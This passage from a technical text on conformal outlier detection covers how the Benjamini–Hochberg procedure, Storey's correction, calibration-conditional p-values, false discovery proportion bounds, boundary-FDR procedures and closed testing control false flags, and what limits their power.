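m0⌊a⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ FDR ≤ αm0/m.

When a is an integer, the two bounds are equal, so the FDR is exactly αm0/m. In the worked example, a = 10, so if five of the ten inputs are inliers, the FDR is exactly 5%, whichever detector is used and whatever scores it gives the outliers.

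Marandon and colleagues derive both bounds from an exact formula. Pool the score of an inlier i with the n calibration scores. Let Kᵢ be the number of inputs that BH would flag if i had the highest score in the pool and a p-value of zero. Moving i down to its actual rank changes only the p-values of inputs that outscore it, and those remain no larger than pᵢ. BH therefore flags i exactly when pᵢ ≤ αKᵢ/m, and when it does, it flags Kᵢ inputs in total. The actual rank of i is independent of Kᵢ and equally likely to be any of the n + 1 positions, so

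FDR = sum over inliers i of E[⌊aKᵢ⌋ / ((n + 1)Kᵢ)].

The only loss comes from rounding aKᵢ down. Since ⌊aKᵢ⌋ lies between ⌊a⌋Kᵢ and aKᵢ, both bounds follow.

With n = 999, α = 0.1 and a batch of 60 inliers, a is about 1.67 and the FDR lies between 6% and 10%. Increasing n to 1,199 makes a = 2 and the FDR exactly 10%. When the calibration data come from a simulator, and the operator can choose n freely, Mary and Roquain suggest the smallest n that makes a an integer. If a is below 1, the lower bound is zero, and BH cannot flag a single input on its own, even one that outscores the whole calibration set. (The effect of the calibration size on power is a later topic.)

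Mary and Roquain show that when a is an integer, BH flags exactly the same inputs with the naive p-value, C/n, as with the conformal p-value, which includes the added 1. At other calibration sizes in their simulations, BH with naive p-values exceeded its target false discovery rate.

### Storey's correction

If half of a batch are outliers, BH with α = 0.1 has an FDR of at most 5%, so the operator is being stricter than intended. Someone who knew the share of inliers, m0/m, could run BH at α divided by that share and flag more inputs. Storey's correction estimates the share from the p-values. It uses a cutoff λ, fixed in advance, and the estimate

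π̂₀ = (1 + number of p-values ≥ λ) / (m(1 − λ)).

Most outliers have small p-values, so the p-values above λ come mainly from inliers. An inlier's p-value exceeds λ with probability about 1 − λ, so dividing the number of p-values above λ by 1 − λ estimates the total number of inliers. The operator then runs BH at level α/π̂₀, where π̂₀ is the estimated proportion of inputs that are inliers.

In the worked example with λ = 0.5, three p-values are at least λ, so π̂₀ = 4/5 = 0.8 and the level rises from 0.1 to 0.125. BH still flags the same five inputs. If the sixth p-value were 0.07 instead of 0.21, BH would flag that input only with the correction, because 0.07 is above the ordinary limit of 0.06 but below the corrected limit of 0.075. The correction can also make BH stricter. With five p-values at or above 0.5, π̂₀ would be 1.2 and the level would fall to about 0.083.

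Bates and colleagues warn that BH with Storey's correction can exceed its target FDR for p-values that are merely PRDS. Chance can make many inliers' p-values small at once, which also lowers the estimated proportion of inliers, π̂₀. For example, suppose all ten inputs are inliers and share one p-value, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. These p-values are PRDS, and ordinary BH at α = 0.1 flags the whole batch with probability 10%, which meets the target. With the correction at λ = 0.5, whenever the shared p-value is below 0.5, no p-values lie above λ, so π̂₀ = 0.2 and the level rises to 0.5. BH then falsely flags all ten inputs. This happens half the time, so the FDR is 50%.

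Conformal p-values depend on each other much less strongly. Even when one inlier has the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1), the other inliers' p-values still vary. Bates and colleagues use this minimum p-value to prove that BH with Storey's correction keeps the FDR at or below α when the scores are continuous and λ is a multiple of 1/(n + 1).

Marandon and colleagues extend the result to exchangeable scores by finding a worst case for each inlier i. In this case every outlier has a p-value of zero and i has the smallest possible p-value. Let N be the number of other inliers with p-values of at least λ. The FDR is then at most

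α × m0 × E[(1 − λ) / (1 + N)].

It remains to show that this is at most α. Given the calibration scores, each of the other m0 − 1 inliers has a p-value of at least λ with the same probability B, independently of the rest. N is therefore binomial, which makes the mean of 1/(1 + N) at most 1/(m0B). If λ = K/(n + 1) for a whole number K from 2 to n, the average of 1/B over calibration sets is exactly 1/(1 − λ). The factors m0 and 1 − λ cancel, leaving a bound of α.

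Marandon and colleagues simulated 100 inputs, ten of them outliers, and added the same random shift to every score, including the 1,000 calibration scores. Storey's version of BH went well over its 20% target with exact p-values when the shift was large compared with the individual noise. It stayed within the target with conformal p-values and also found more outliers, because shifting all the scores equally does not change their ranks.

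Marandon and colleagues prove the same guarantee for another estimate of the inlier share, (m − k₀ + 1)/(m(1 − q)). Here q is the k₀th-smallest p-value, and the operator fixes k₀ in advance. In the worked example, k₀ = 5 gives an estimate of 6/(10 × 0.952), or about 0.63.

### What the operator must fix in advance

The proofs treat α as a constant, so the operator must choose it before seeing the p-values. Raising α until an interesting input gets a flag is a different procedure, and these proofs do not cover it. (Methods that allow such changes come later.)

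The operator must also choose which inputs form the batch without looking at their p-values. Suppose 10,000 inputs are all inliers, and the operator keeps only the roughly 500 with p ≤ 0.05 and runs BH on them with α = 0.1. The largest p-value is below the last limit of 0.1, so BH flags all 500 inputs, all of them falsely. A batch of everything that arrived on Tuesday is fine, provided Tuesday's inliers are exchangeable with the calibration data. If the operator needs a decision on each input as it arrives, BH has no complete batch to sort, and different rules are needed.

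The FDR is an average over calibration sets, so BH would meet a 10% target if half of the sets led to an FDR of 4% and the other half to 16%. An operator who used the same set from the worse half every day would see the share of false flags average 16% over the year.

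## Guarantees for the calibration set in hand

Bates and colleagues imagine a company that buys an expensive set of clean data and uses it to build a system that screens future inputs. Marginal validity and the bound on the false discovery rate hold only on average over calibration sets, so they do not protect a company whose only set is an unlucky one. Angelopoulos and colleagues add that an average guarantee does not rule out a calibration set so unusual that the method errs on nearly all future inputs.

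### How far the false-alarm rate can stray

Suppose the inliers' scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and the operator flags inputs with p ≤ α. For a given calibration set, the true false-alarm rate is the share of all inliers that score above the ℓth-highest calibration score, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down.

To find how this rate varies between calibration sets, replace each calibration score with the share of all inliers that score above it. These n shares are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whichever detector produced the scores. The highest score has the smallest share, so the false-alarm rate is the ℓth-smallest of n uniform numbers. This quantity has a known distribution:

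false-alarm rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ).

Its mean is ℓ/(n + 1), and its variance is ℓ(n + 1 − ℓ)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)). Bates and colleagues credit this result to a 2012 paper by Vovk.

Counting also gives the chance of an unlucky calibration set. The false-alarm rate exceeds x exactly when fewer than ℓ calibration inputs fall among the most unusual fraction x of inliers. For example, ℓ is 1 when n = 100 and α = 0.01, so the rate exceeds 1.5% if no calibration input comes from the most unusual 1.5% of inliers. This happens with probability 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 22%.

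| n | α | Mean false-alarm rate | Standard deviation | Chance of an unlucky set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.9% | 3.0 points | 5.5% for a rate above 15% |
| 1,600 | 0.1 | 10.0% | 0.75 points | 0.5% for a rate above 12% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99% | 0.98 points | 22% for a rate above 1.5% |
| 1,600 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.25 points | 3.3% for a rate above 1.5% |

The standard deviation divided by the mean is about 1/√(nα), so it depends mainly on nα, the approximate number of calibration scores beyond the cutoff. With 1,600 calibration points, nα is 160 at α = 0.1 but only 16 at α = 0.01.

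The common rule of thumb of using 1,000 calibration points is less adequate when α is small. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* calls that number sufficient for most purposes, and *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) recommends it for α = 0.1, where about 96% of calibration sets give an error rate between 8% and 12%. But at α = 0.01, the standard deviation of the error rate across calibration sets of 1,000 points is almost a third of the target rate. Reducing it to a tenth of the target takes about 10,000 points.

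An operator who will only ever use one threshold can simply lower the p-value cutoff until the Beta distribution gives a probability of at least 1 − δ that the true false-alarm rate is at most α. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this approach for prediction sets. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, it means flagging inputs that outscore the 41st-highest calibration score instead of the 50th-highest at α = 0.05, and the 6th-highest instead of the 10th-highest at α = 0.01.

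The Beta distribution can also be used to choose the number of calibration points. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses its inverse to do this for a method that predicts which states a system can reach. In the simplest case for outlier detection, an operator flags only inputs that score higher than every calibration point. The false-alarm rate is then at most α with probability 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. For this probability to be at least 1 − δ, with α = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the operator needs 230 calibration points, while marginal validity requires only 99.

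Testing the rule on fresh inliers adds a second source of random variation. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the observed rate then follows a beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for the randomness of both the calibration set and the test set. With n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and 1,000 test inliers, the standard deviation of the observed rate is about 1.3 percentage points, so an observed rate of 12% does not prove that there is a programming error. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the exact distribution for exchangeable data and uses it to give a criterion for choosing n.

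If scores can tie, false-alarm rates tend to be lower, so the Beta distribution describes the worst case. The Beta result depends more on independence than on the absence of ties. Suppose someone draws n calibration inputs and one new input without replacement from a fixed pool of n + 1 inliers. The draws are exchangeable, so marginal validity holds. But the calibration set determines the new input, so the probability of a false alarm given that set is either 0 or 1.

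Splitting the data also matters. The original conformal method instead scores each new input together with all the reference data, and Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a contrived score for which its prediction sets can miss every future point. As n grows, the share of datasets on which this happens approaches at least α.

### Validity at every threshold

The remedy for a single threshold is not enough for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), which chooses its cutoff after seeing the batch. A calibration set can be harmless at 0.05 and misleading at 0.002. Bates and colleagues therefore ask for adjusted p-values p̃ that are valid at all thresholds at once:

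P( P(p̃ ≤ t | calibration set) ≤ t for every t between 0 and 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over a new inlier, with the calibration set fixed, and the outer probability is over the draw of the calibration set. This property is called calibration-conditional validity. With δ = 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance of drawing a calibration set for which the p-values are valid at every threshold. It resembles the tolerance regions that Samuel Wilks studied in the 1940s, which contain, say, at least 80% of a population with 99% probability.

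Unadjusted conformal p-values almost never have this property. For continuous scores, the probability that a calibration set is valid at every threshold is exactly 1/(n + 1). Suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into n + 1 equal cells, and the n uniform numbers fall into them. The p-values are valid at every threshold if, for each k from 1 to n, the first k cells contain at least k numbers. If the cells are joined into a circle, exactly one of the n + 1 possible starting cells always satisfies this condition, and each cell is equally likely to be the actual starting cell. With 1,000 calibration points, fewer than one set in a thousand is valid at every threshold, although many of the violations are slight.

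### From uniform numbers to adjusted p-values

Bates and colleagues reduce the problem to one about uniform random numbers. Let U₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ U₍ₙ₎ be n independent uniform numbers in increasing order. Find bounds b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that

P(U₍₁₎ ≤ b₁, …, U₍ₙ₎ ≤ bₙ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Then replace each p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ, and leave a p-value of 1 unchanged.

The adjustment works because the probability that an inlier gets p ≤ i/(n + 1) depends on the calibration set and is distributed like U₍ᵢ₎. With probability at least 1 − δ, this probability is at most bᵢ for every i. An inlier's adjusted p-value is then at most bᵢ with probability at most bᵢ, for every i. The same guarantee holds for thresholds between two bounds, because the adjusted p-value never falls between them.

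The bounds depend only on n and δ, so the operator can prepare a lookup table before collecting any data. The adjustment never reverses the order of two inputs.

### Four sets of bounds

Many sequences of bounds satisfy the condition, and they differ in where they are tight. BH's results depend on the small p-values, so a useful sequence keeps b₁, b₂ and the next few bounds low, even if the later ones are loose.

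The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality (DKWM) is the standard limit on how far an observed distribution can stray from the true one. It gives

bᵢ = min(i/n + √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), 1).

For n = 1,000 calibration scores and δ = 0.1, the correction from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality adds about 0.039 to every p-value, so the smallest rises from 0.001 to about 0.040. The inequality is loose for small p-values because it makes the same allowance at every cutoff, while the actual error varies. The observed share of scores beyond a cutoff has a standard deviation of √(t(1 − t)/n), where t is the true share. This is 0.016 at t = 0.5 but only 0.001 at t = 0.001, so the allowance is nearly 40 standard deviations for the smallest p-values.

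The generalized Simes inequality avoids this by giving up on large p-values. It has a tuning parameter k, a whole number from 1 to n, and its bounds are

bᵢ = 1 − [δ × (n + 1 − i)(n − i)…(n + 2 − i − k) / (n(n − 1)…(n + 1 − k))]^(1/k).

The numerator and denominator of the fraction each have k factors, which cancel when i = 1, leaving b₁ = 1 − δ^(1/k). The last k − 1 bounds equal 1, so the inequality does not constrain the largest p-values and can be stricter for the small ones.

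Bates and colleagues choose k = n/2. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, this raises the smallest p-value from about 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377. Setting k = n would raise the smallest p-value only to 0.0023, but every other p-value would become 1. No valid adjustment can put the smallest p-value below 0.0023, because the smallest of 1,000 uniform random numbers has a greater than 10% chance of exceeding any lower value.

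With k = n/2, the Simes bounds inflate small p-values by about 39% however large n becomes. The DKWM allowance shrinks as n grows, and Bates and colleagues found that with 10,000 calibration points its bounds were lower than the Simes bounds for p-values above about 0.03. They also tried a linear bound, but in most of their comparisons the Simes bounds were lower for small p-values.

The asymptotic adjustment scales the allowance to the size of the error:

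bᵢ = min(i/n + cₙ √(i(n − i)) / (n√n), 1).

The second term is cₙ estimated standard deviations of the observed share i/n. The multiplier comes from a 1979 result by Friedhelm Eicker on how large the scaled error becomes at its worst point:

cₙ = [−log(−log(1 − δ)) + 2 log log n + ½ log log log n − ½ log π] / √(2 log log n).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, cₙ is about 2.99, so the smallest p-value becomes about 0.0040. The relative increase is roughly cₙ/√i, which is about 300% for the smallest p-value and 28% for the hundredth-smallest. Because cₙ grows extremely slowly with n, the relative increase for any fixed p-value tends to zero. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of large n.

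| Original p-value (n = 1,000, δ = 0.1) | DKWM | Simes, k = 500 | Asymptotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.0046 | 0.0040 |
| 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.017 | 0.019 |
| 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| 0.100 | 0.139 | 0.142 | 0.128 |

The Monte Carlo adjustment combines the last two methods by taking the lower of the Simes bound and an asymptotic bound at each i. This makes a violation more likely, so the method first raises the asymptotic curve. It simulates many samples of n uniform numbers and finds the lowest asymptotic curve for which at least a fraction 1 − δ of the samples satisfy all the combined bounds. Such a curve always exists, because when the curve is high enough, the Simes bound is the lower one at every i, and the Simes bounds are already valid.

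The result is valid at any sample size, apart from simulation error. For n = 1,000 it is indistinguishable from Simes at the smallest p-values and stays close to the asymptotic curve at larger ones. The search takes a few seconds for n up to 10,000 when δ = 0.1. Bates and colleagues' software also replaces the curve above 0.5 with a straight line, which loosens the bounds where p-values are too large to matter and allows slightly tighter ones elsewhere.

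For a single test at α = 0.05 with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the unadjusted rule uses the 50th-highest calibration score as its cutoff. Adjusting for that threshold alone moves the cutoff to the 41st-highest score. Adjustments that are valid at every threshold move it further, to the 33rd with either the Simes or the asymptotic adjustment and to the 11th with DKWM.

### Why any procedure for independent p-values will do

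Once the calibration set is fixed, each adjusted p-value depends only on its own input. If the inliers in the batch are independent of each other and of the outliers, so are their adjusted p-values. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) explain in *Beyond Validity* that BH therefore meets the original 1995 conditions for independent p-values whenever the calibration set satisfies the bounds. The false discovery rate for that set is then at most αm0/m. This guarantee holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets and requires no argument about positive dependence.

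The same reasoning applies to Storey's correction, Fisher's combination test and any other method that assumes independent p-values, but only if the inliers in the batch do not depend on each other for reasons unrelated to calibration.

The Simes adjustment affects BH most when few inputs stand out. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, it multiplies the smallest p-value by 4.6 and larger ones by less, such as about 1.5 for a p-value of 0.025. BH at α = 0.1 with the adjustment therefore still flags every input it would flag at α = 0.022 without it.

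Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that the adjustment also raises the smallest nonzero number of inputs that BH can flag. In a batch of 1,000 inputs with α = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the Simes adjustment at δ = 0.1 raises this minimum from 10 to 46.

A method designed for one test can be less conservative. Bates and colleagues show that if the batch grows in proportion to the calibration set, Fisher's test on adjusted p-values becomes so conservative that its false-alarm rate tends to zero. They avoid this by correcting Fisher's cutoff directly for the calibration set in hand, but their correction works only for tests that add up evidence as Fisher's does.

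### A false-alarm curve for raw scores

Some operators prefer to set a cutoff on the detector's score and want to know how often it will flag inliers. The same bounds answer this for every possible cutoff at once. Suppose C calibration scores are at or above a cutoff s. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

share of inliers that score at or above s ≤ b_(C+1), for every s.

This holds because s lies above the (C + 1)th-highest calibration score, so any inlier that scores at least s also exceeds that score. When C = n, the bound is 1. The right side is also the adjusted p-value of an input that scores exactly s.

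With n = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and the Simes bounds, if 24 calibration scores reach a cutoff, its observed false-alarm rate is 2.4% and the upper bound is 3.77%. The bounds hold for all cutoffs simultaneously, so the operator can look at the whole curve before choosing one. A bound for a single cutoff would not allow this, since the operator might pick the cutoff that happened to look best on the calibration set. In an example with an isolation forest, simulated data and 1,000 calibration points, Bates and colleagues find that flagging outlier scores above 0.5 very likely gives a false-alarm rate below 2.5%.

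The curve bounds the share of inliers that the operator flags, not the share of flags that are inliers.

### Whether the guarantee is worth its price

The case for adjusting the p-values is strongest when false flags have serious consequences and the same calibration set, whether a lucky or unlucky draw, will be used for a long time. Adjusted p-values keep the average guarantee because the adjustments only raise them.

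A guarantee for the calibration set in hand is less useful to an organisation that calibrates hundreds of detectors on separate data or draws a fresh calibration set every week. The organisation's total number of false alarms will be close to the average, which marginal validity already controls. The guarantee also adds less when a single calibration set is very large. At α = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points across calibration sets.

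The main objection to the adjustment is the loss of power, which later simulations show can be nearly total with 1,000 calibration points. Bates and colleagues leave practitioners to weigh the added assurance against the outliers they may miss. With 1,000 points, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.25 lowers the smallest Simes-adjusted p-value from 0.0046 to 0.0028, but up to one calibration set in four may then break the guarantee. Collecting more clean data helps more, because it reduces both the variation between calibration sets and the adjustment needed to guard against it. With 10,000 points and δ = 0.1, the smallest adjusted p-value is about 0.0005, half the smallest unadjusted p-value with 1,000 points.

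The stronger guarantee is usually practical with several thousand clean inputs and outliers that are not too rare. With only a few hundred clean inputs, an operator looking for a handful of outliers in a large batch would probably flag nothing after adjusting for the stronger guarantee. That operator would do better to accept the average guarantee while gathering more data.

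## How wrong one batch of flags can be

Even when the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) within its target, the share of false flags in a single batch can be much higher, especially when there are few flags.

If a batch of 1,000 inputs contains ten outliers that outscore every inlier and all 999 calibration points, BH at α = 0.1 flags all ten, along with any inliers that also outscore every calibration point. The FDR is about 8%, and half of such batches contain no false flags. But in 12% of them at least three inliers are flagged, so at least 23% of the flags are false, and in 3% of them at least a third are false. Calibration-conditional p-values don't prevent this, because for a given calibration set they still limit only the average share of false flags over batches.

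### Raising α after a disappointing result

Song and colleagues describe a scientist who applies BH to 100 p-values at α = 0.05 and gets only two discoveries. The scientist then tries α = 0.1 and gets more, but the FDR guarantee no longer applies, because the scientist did not fix that level in advance.

In the extreme case, a batch contains only inliers and the operator keeps raising α until BH flags something. BH eventually will, since it flags everything at α = 1, and every flag will be false. The α at which the operator stops gives no information about the error rate.

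Song and colleagues tested a milder version on 30,060 pairs of drugs and disease targets. The task was to select pairs that bind strongly, using a type of conformal p-value for which a small value is evidence of strong binding. A simulated analyst started at α = 0.05 and raised it in steps of 0.05 until BH selected at least 5% of the candidates. The true share of wrong selections was higher than the final α.

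Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, use e-variables for the same selection task. E-variables are non-negative measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Their method lets the analyst choose the FDR level after seeing the data. Song and colleagues instead bound the false discovery proportion (FDP) of the observed batch.

### A bound at every threshold

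An operator who flags every input with p ≤ t knows the number of flags, R(t), but not how many of the flagged inputs are inliers. Song and colleagues bound the number of flagged inliers for all t at once by simulating the joint distribution of the inliers' p-values.

The method simulates B batches of m inliers. For each batch it computes F(t), the share of p-values at or below t, and finds the largest value of

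(F(t) − t) / √(t(1 − t))

for t between 0.01 and 0.99. This measures how far the batch strays above its expected curve at its worst point. The method sorts the B results from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (1 − δ)(B + 1), rounded up. For B = 99 and δ = 0.1, that is the 90th. Calling this value c, the envelope is

G(t) = t + c√(t(1 − t)),

or 1 if that is smaller. Below t = 0.01 the method uses G(0.01), and above t = 0.99 it uses 1.

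The proof uses the same rank argument that makes a single conformal p-value valid. A real batch of m inliers is exchangeable with the B simulated ones, so its worst point is at most c with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for any B, although a small B makes c more variable.

A batch with outliers has fewer than m inliers, and the operator doesn't know how many. Song and colleagues imagine replacing each outlier with another inlier, which can only increase the number of inliers with p ≤ t. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

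FDP(t) ≤ mG(t) / max(1, R(t)) for every t.

The operator can inspect the results, try several thresholds and keep whichever gives the most useful list. The operator can also choose a cutoff with BH and then look up the bound at that cutoff. But the operator has to fix the shape of the envelope before looking at the p-values.

### Why the shape of the envelope matters

Gazin and colleagues had already derived a bound of this kind from a concentration inequality, which limits how far a random curve can deviate from its average. Their envelope is t + λ, with the same λ at every threshold t. For n = m = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, λ is about 0.062, so the bound allows for about 62 more false flags than expected at any threshold.

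Like the DKWM adjustment to p-values, this bound is far too generous at small thresholds. In this example, the envelope of Song and colleagues allows roughly three standard deviations at every threshold:

| Threshold t | Expected false flags among 1,000 inliers | Standard deviation | Extra flags allowed by a constant λ | Extra flags allowed by three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 4.4 | 62 | 13 |
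| 0.05 | 50 | 9.7 | 62 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 22 | 62 | 67 |

Suppose 100 inputs in the batch have p ≤ 0.01. With the constant allowance, up to 72 of these flags could be false, a limit that is almost useless. With an allowance of three standard deviations, the limit is about 23. The constant allowance gives a slightly lower limit near t = 0.5, but few operators would flag half of their inputs.

Gazin and colleagues had suggested finding λ by simulation, which would lower it to about 0.048 here, and trying other shapes. Song and colleagues develop this idea and add two refinements. The first uses the fact that five more flags can add at most five false ones, so if at most 23 of the first 100 flags are false, at most 28 of the first 105 are, even if the envelope allows more. The second puts an upper bound on the number of inliers in the batch. Inliers' p-values spread over the range from 0 to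 1, so a batch with few large p-values can't contain many inliers.

To test the bound on outlier detection, Song and colleagues trained a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around clean data, on 1,000 simulated inliers with 50 features. They used another 1,000 inliers for calibration and screened batches of 1,000 inputs, 10% of them outliers. The bound stayed above the true FDP at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs, against a target of 90%. In the drug experiment, it did so in 92 of 100 runs. They also varied the strength of the outliers, and their share of the batch from 10% to 30%. In every setting, their bound with both refinements was substantially tighter than Gazin and colleagues' bound.

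Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bound valid at every threshold can be loose at any particular one, such as the BH cutoff. The 90% probability is over random draws of both the calibration set and the batch. So if an operator screens a new batch every day with the same unlucky calibration set, the bound could fail on many days.

### The last inputs on the list

Even when a batch's FDP is low, the false flags tend to concentrate among the inputs that BH only just flags. Gao, Roquain and Xiang (2026), in *Conformal novelty detection with false discovery rate control at the boundary*, show this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They treated animals as inliers and vehicles as outliers, with 2,000 calibration images and batches of 500 animals and 500 vehicles. Because half of each batch were inliers, BH at α = 0.2 had an FDR of at most 10%. In one batch it flagged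 497 images, and 11 of the 20 closest to the cutoff were animals.

The ten-input example used earlier to introduce BH shows how this happens. BH at α = 0.1 flagged the inputs with p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.031 and 0.048, and an estimated 9.6% of these flags were false. If all ten inputs were inliers, we would expect 0.12 of them to have p-values up to 0.012, which is 4% of the three inputs flagged in that range. We would expect another 0.36 between 0.012 and 0.048, which is 18% of the two inputs flagged there. The first three flags lower the overall estimate enough for BH to include the last two.

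The boundary false discovery rate (boundary FDR) is the probability that the lowest-scoring flagged input is an inlier, counting the case of no flags as zero. Soloff, Xiang and Fithian proposed the support line procedure in 2024 to control it. This procedure flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values, for the k that maximises

αk/m − (kth-smallest p-value).

BH takes the largest k for which this difference is not negative, while the support line procedure takes the k for which it is greatest. In the example, the differences for k = 1 to 5 are 0.009, 0.016, 0.018, 0.009 and 0.002, so the support line procedure flags three inputs, while BH flags five. In the geometric description given by *Adaptive procedures for boundary FDR control* (2026), a line of slope α/m rises from below a plot of the sorted p-values against their ranks, and the rank at which it first touches the plot is the number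 of flags. If the inliers' p-values are independent and uniform, the boundary FDR is exactly αm0/m, where m0 is the number of inliers.

### Why ties break the support line

Gao and colleagues prove that this result can fail badly for conformal p-values, because their lowest possible value is 1/(n + 1). Suppose n = m = 1,000, α = 0.1, and the batch contains 100 outliers that all outscore every inlier and every calibration point. The boundary FDR should then be at most 9%. The outliers all have p-values of 1/1,001, and so does any inlier that outscores the whole calibration set. Flagging such an inlier raises αk/m without raising the p-value, so the procedure always includes it, and the last flag is then false. This happens whenever an inlier has the highest of the 1,900 scores from calibration points and inliers, which has probability 900/1,900, or 47%.

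They also prove that the boundary FDR is never more than αm0/m + m0/(n + 1). Their basic repair, the support line conformal procedure (SLC), compensates for the extra term by running the support line at α − m/(n + 1). In the ten-input example, this lowers the level from 0.1 to 0.09, and the procedure still flags three inputs. But when m/(n + 1) is at least α, SLC flags nothing. To flag anything in a batch of 1,000 inputs at α = 0.1, it needs at least 10,000 calibration points. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, m/(n + 1) is about 0.5 and the target is 0.2, so SLC would flag nothing.

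For smaller calibration sets, Gao and colleagues propose SLC+, which runs SLC on a random subsample of s inputs from the batch. It then flags every input in the full batch that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring input flagged in the subsample. This reduces the correction to s/(n + 1), and the boundary FDR is still at most αm0/m. With a subsample of 100 images from the CIFAR-10 batch, the level falls from 0.2 to 0.15 instead of to zero.

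SLC+ can give a different list if it uses another random subsample. SLC++ takes the median number of flags over many subsamples, which makes the result more stable but doubles the proven limit on the boundary FDR. Running it at α/2 restores the original limit. Both guarantees for SLC++ also require that the scores are independent and that a higher score always makes an input more likely to be an outlier. Other versions estimate the share of inliers, as Storey's correction does for BH, and can flag more inputs when outliers are common.

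Across 1,000 CIFAR-10 batches, SLC+ consistently flagged fewer images than BH, even when BH ran at half the level. Animals made up much more than 10% of the images that BH flagged at α = 0.2 and SLC+ did not. In simulations with 4,000 calibration points and 2,000 test inputs, the original support line procedure could greatly exceed its target, and SLC flagged nothing at small α. SLC+ met the target and still flagged a reasonable number of inputs. With 12,000 calibration points and 200 test inputs, the three methods gave similar results.

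If a higher score always means an input is more likely to be an outlier, the last flag is the least reliable one, and a limit on the boundary FDR also limits the ordinary FDR. Gao and colleagues doubt that this condition holds exactly for real detectors. Still, the boundary FDR is a sensible target when each individual flag has serious consequences, such as discarding a patient's scan. BH is better for an operator who mainly cares about the total effort wasted on false flags.

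### Counting outliers without identifying them

Sometimes a batch contains clear evidence of outliers, but not enough evidence to flag any single input. Suppose two inputs have p-values of 0.06 and 0.08, and the calibration set is so large that we can ignore their dependence. Neither is significant at the 5% level, and BH flags nothing. Fisher's combination test gives a statistic of 10.7 for the pair, above its cutoff of 9.5. We can conclude with 95% confidence that at least one input is an outlier, but we can't tell which.

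Closed testing extends this reasoning to a whole batch. It tests every subset of the inputs for outliers, using a method such as Fisher's test at level δ. It declares that a subset contains an outlier only if the test rejects that subset and every larger subset that includes it. The lower bound on the number of outliers in the batch is m minus the size of the largest subset not declared to contain one. In the example, closed testing declares an outlier in the pair but not in either input alone, so the bound is 2 − 1 = 1.

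The guarantee depends only on the test of the subset made up of all the true inliers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test does not reject this subset. The largest surviving subset then has at least m0 members, so the bound is at most m − m0, the true number of outliers. In the same event, the lower bounds hold for every group of inputs the operator might pick, even after seeing the data. These bounds also give upper bounds on the FDP. For example, if the lower bound for 100 flagged inputs is 80 outliers, their FDP is bounded by 20%.

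A batch of 10,000 inputs has too many subsets to test one by one, but several tests have shortcuts that avoid this. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (Magnani, Sesia and Solari, 2023) uses these shortcuts in a method called ACODE, which includes Fisher's test and the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test. The latter checks whether the average p-value is unusually low. Both work well when there are many weak outliers. The Simes test, which compares sorted p-values with the BH limits, is better for a few strong outliers.

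Trying every combination of detector and test and reporting the highest count would produce too many errors. ACODE instead chooses a combination using a separate tuning set of inliers and a pool that mixes the calibration and test inputs without marking which are which. This keeps the inliers exchangeable, so the final bound remains valid.

Magnani and colleagues applied ACODE to data from the 2020 Large Hadron Collider Olympics, a contest to find unusual particle collisions in simulated data. Physicists often expect a new particle to produce only a few weak signals among many ordinary collisions. Each test batch had 10,000 collisions, 0% to 15% of them outliers, and the calibration set had 1,000 ordinary ones. With these sizes, BH at α = 0.1 flags either no collisions or at least 100. ACODE's 90% lower bounds were much more informative than the number of collisions BH flagged, especially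 with the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney or Fisher test. ACODE also did nearly as well as the best combination of detector and test, which an analyst would not know in advance.

In another experiment, an adversary generated each outlier by drawing three inliers and keeping the one closest to a detector's decision boundary. Each outlier was an ordinary input on its own, but the outliers' scores were less spread out than those of normal inliers. Fisher's test, the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test and the other standard choices were ineffective, but a test that estimated the distribution of the outliers' scores from the data detected them.

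## How many outliers are found

The sizes of the batch and the calibration set limit how many outliers the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) can find, and an operator can calculate these limits before training a detector. Within them, power depends mainly on how many outliers score higher than nearly all inliers.

### Limits that apply to every detector

BH flags k inputs only if the kth-smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and no conformal p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1). BH therefore flags either nothing or at least

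m / (α(n + 1))

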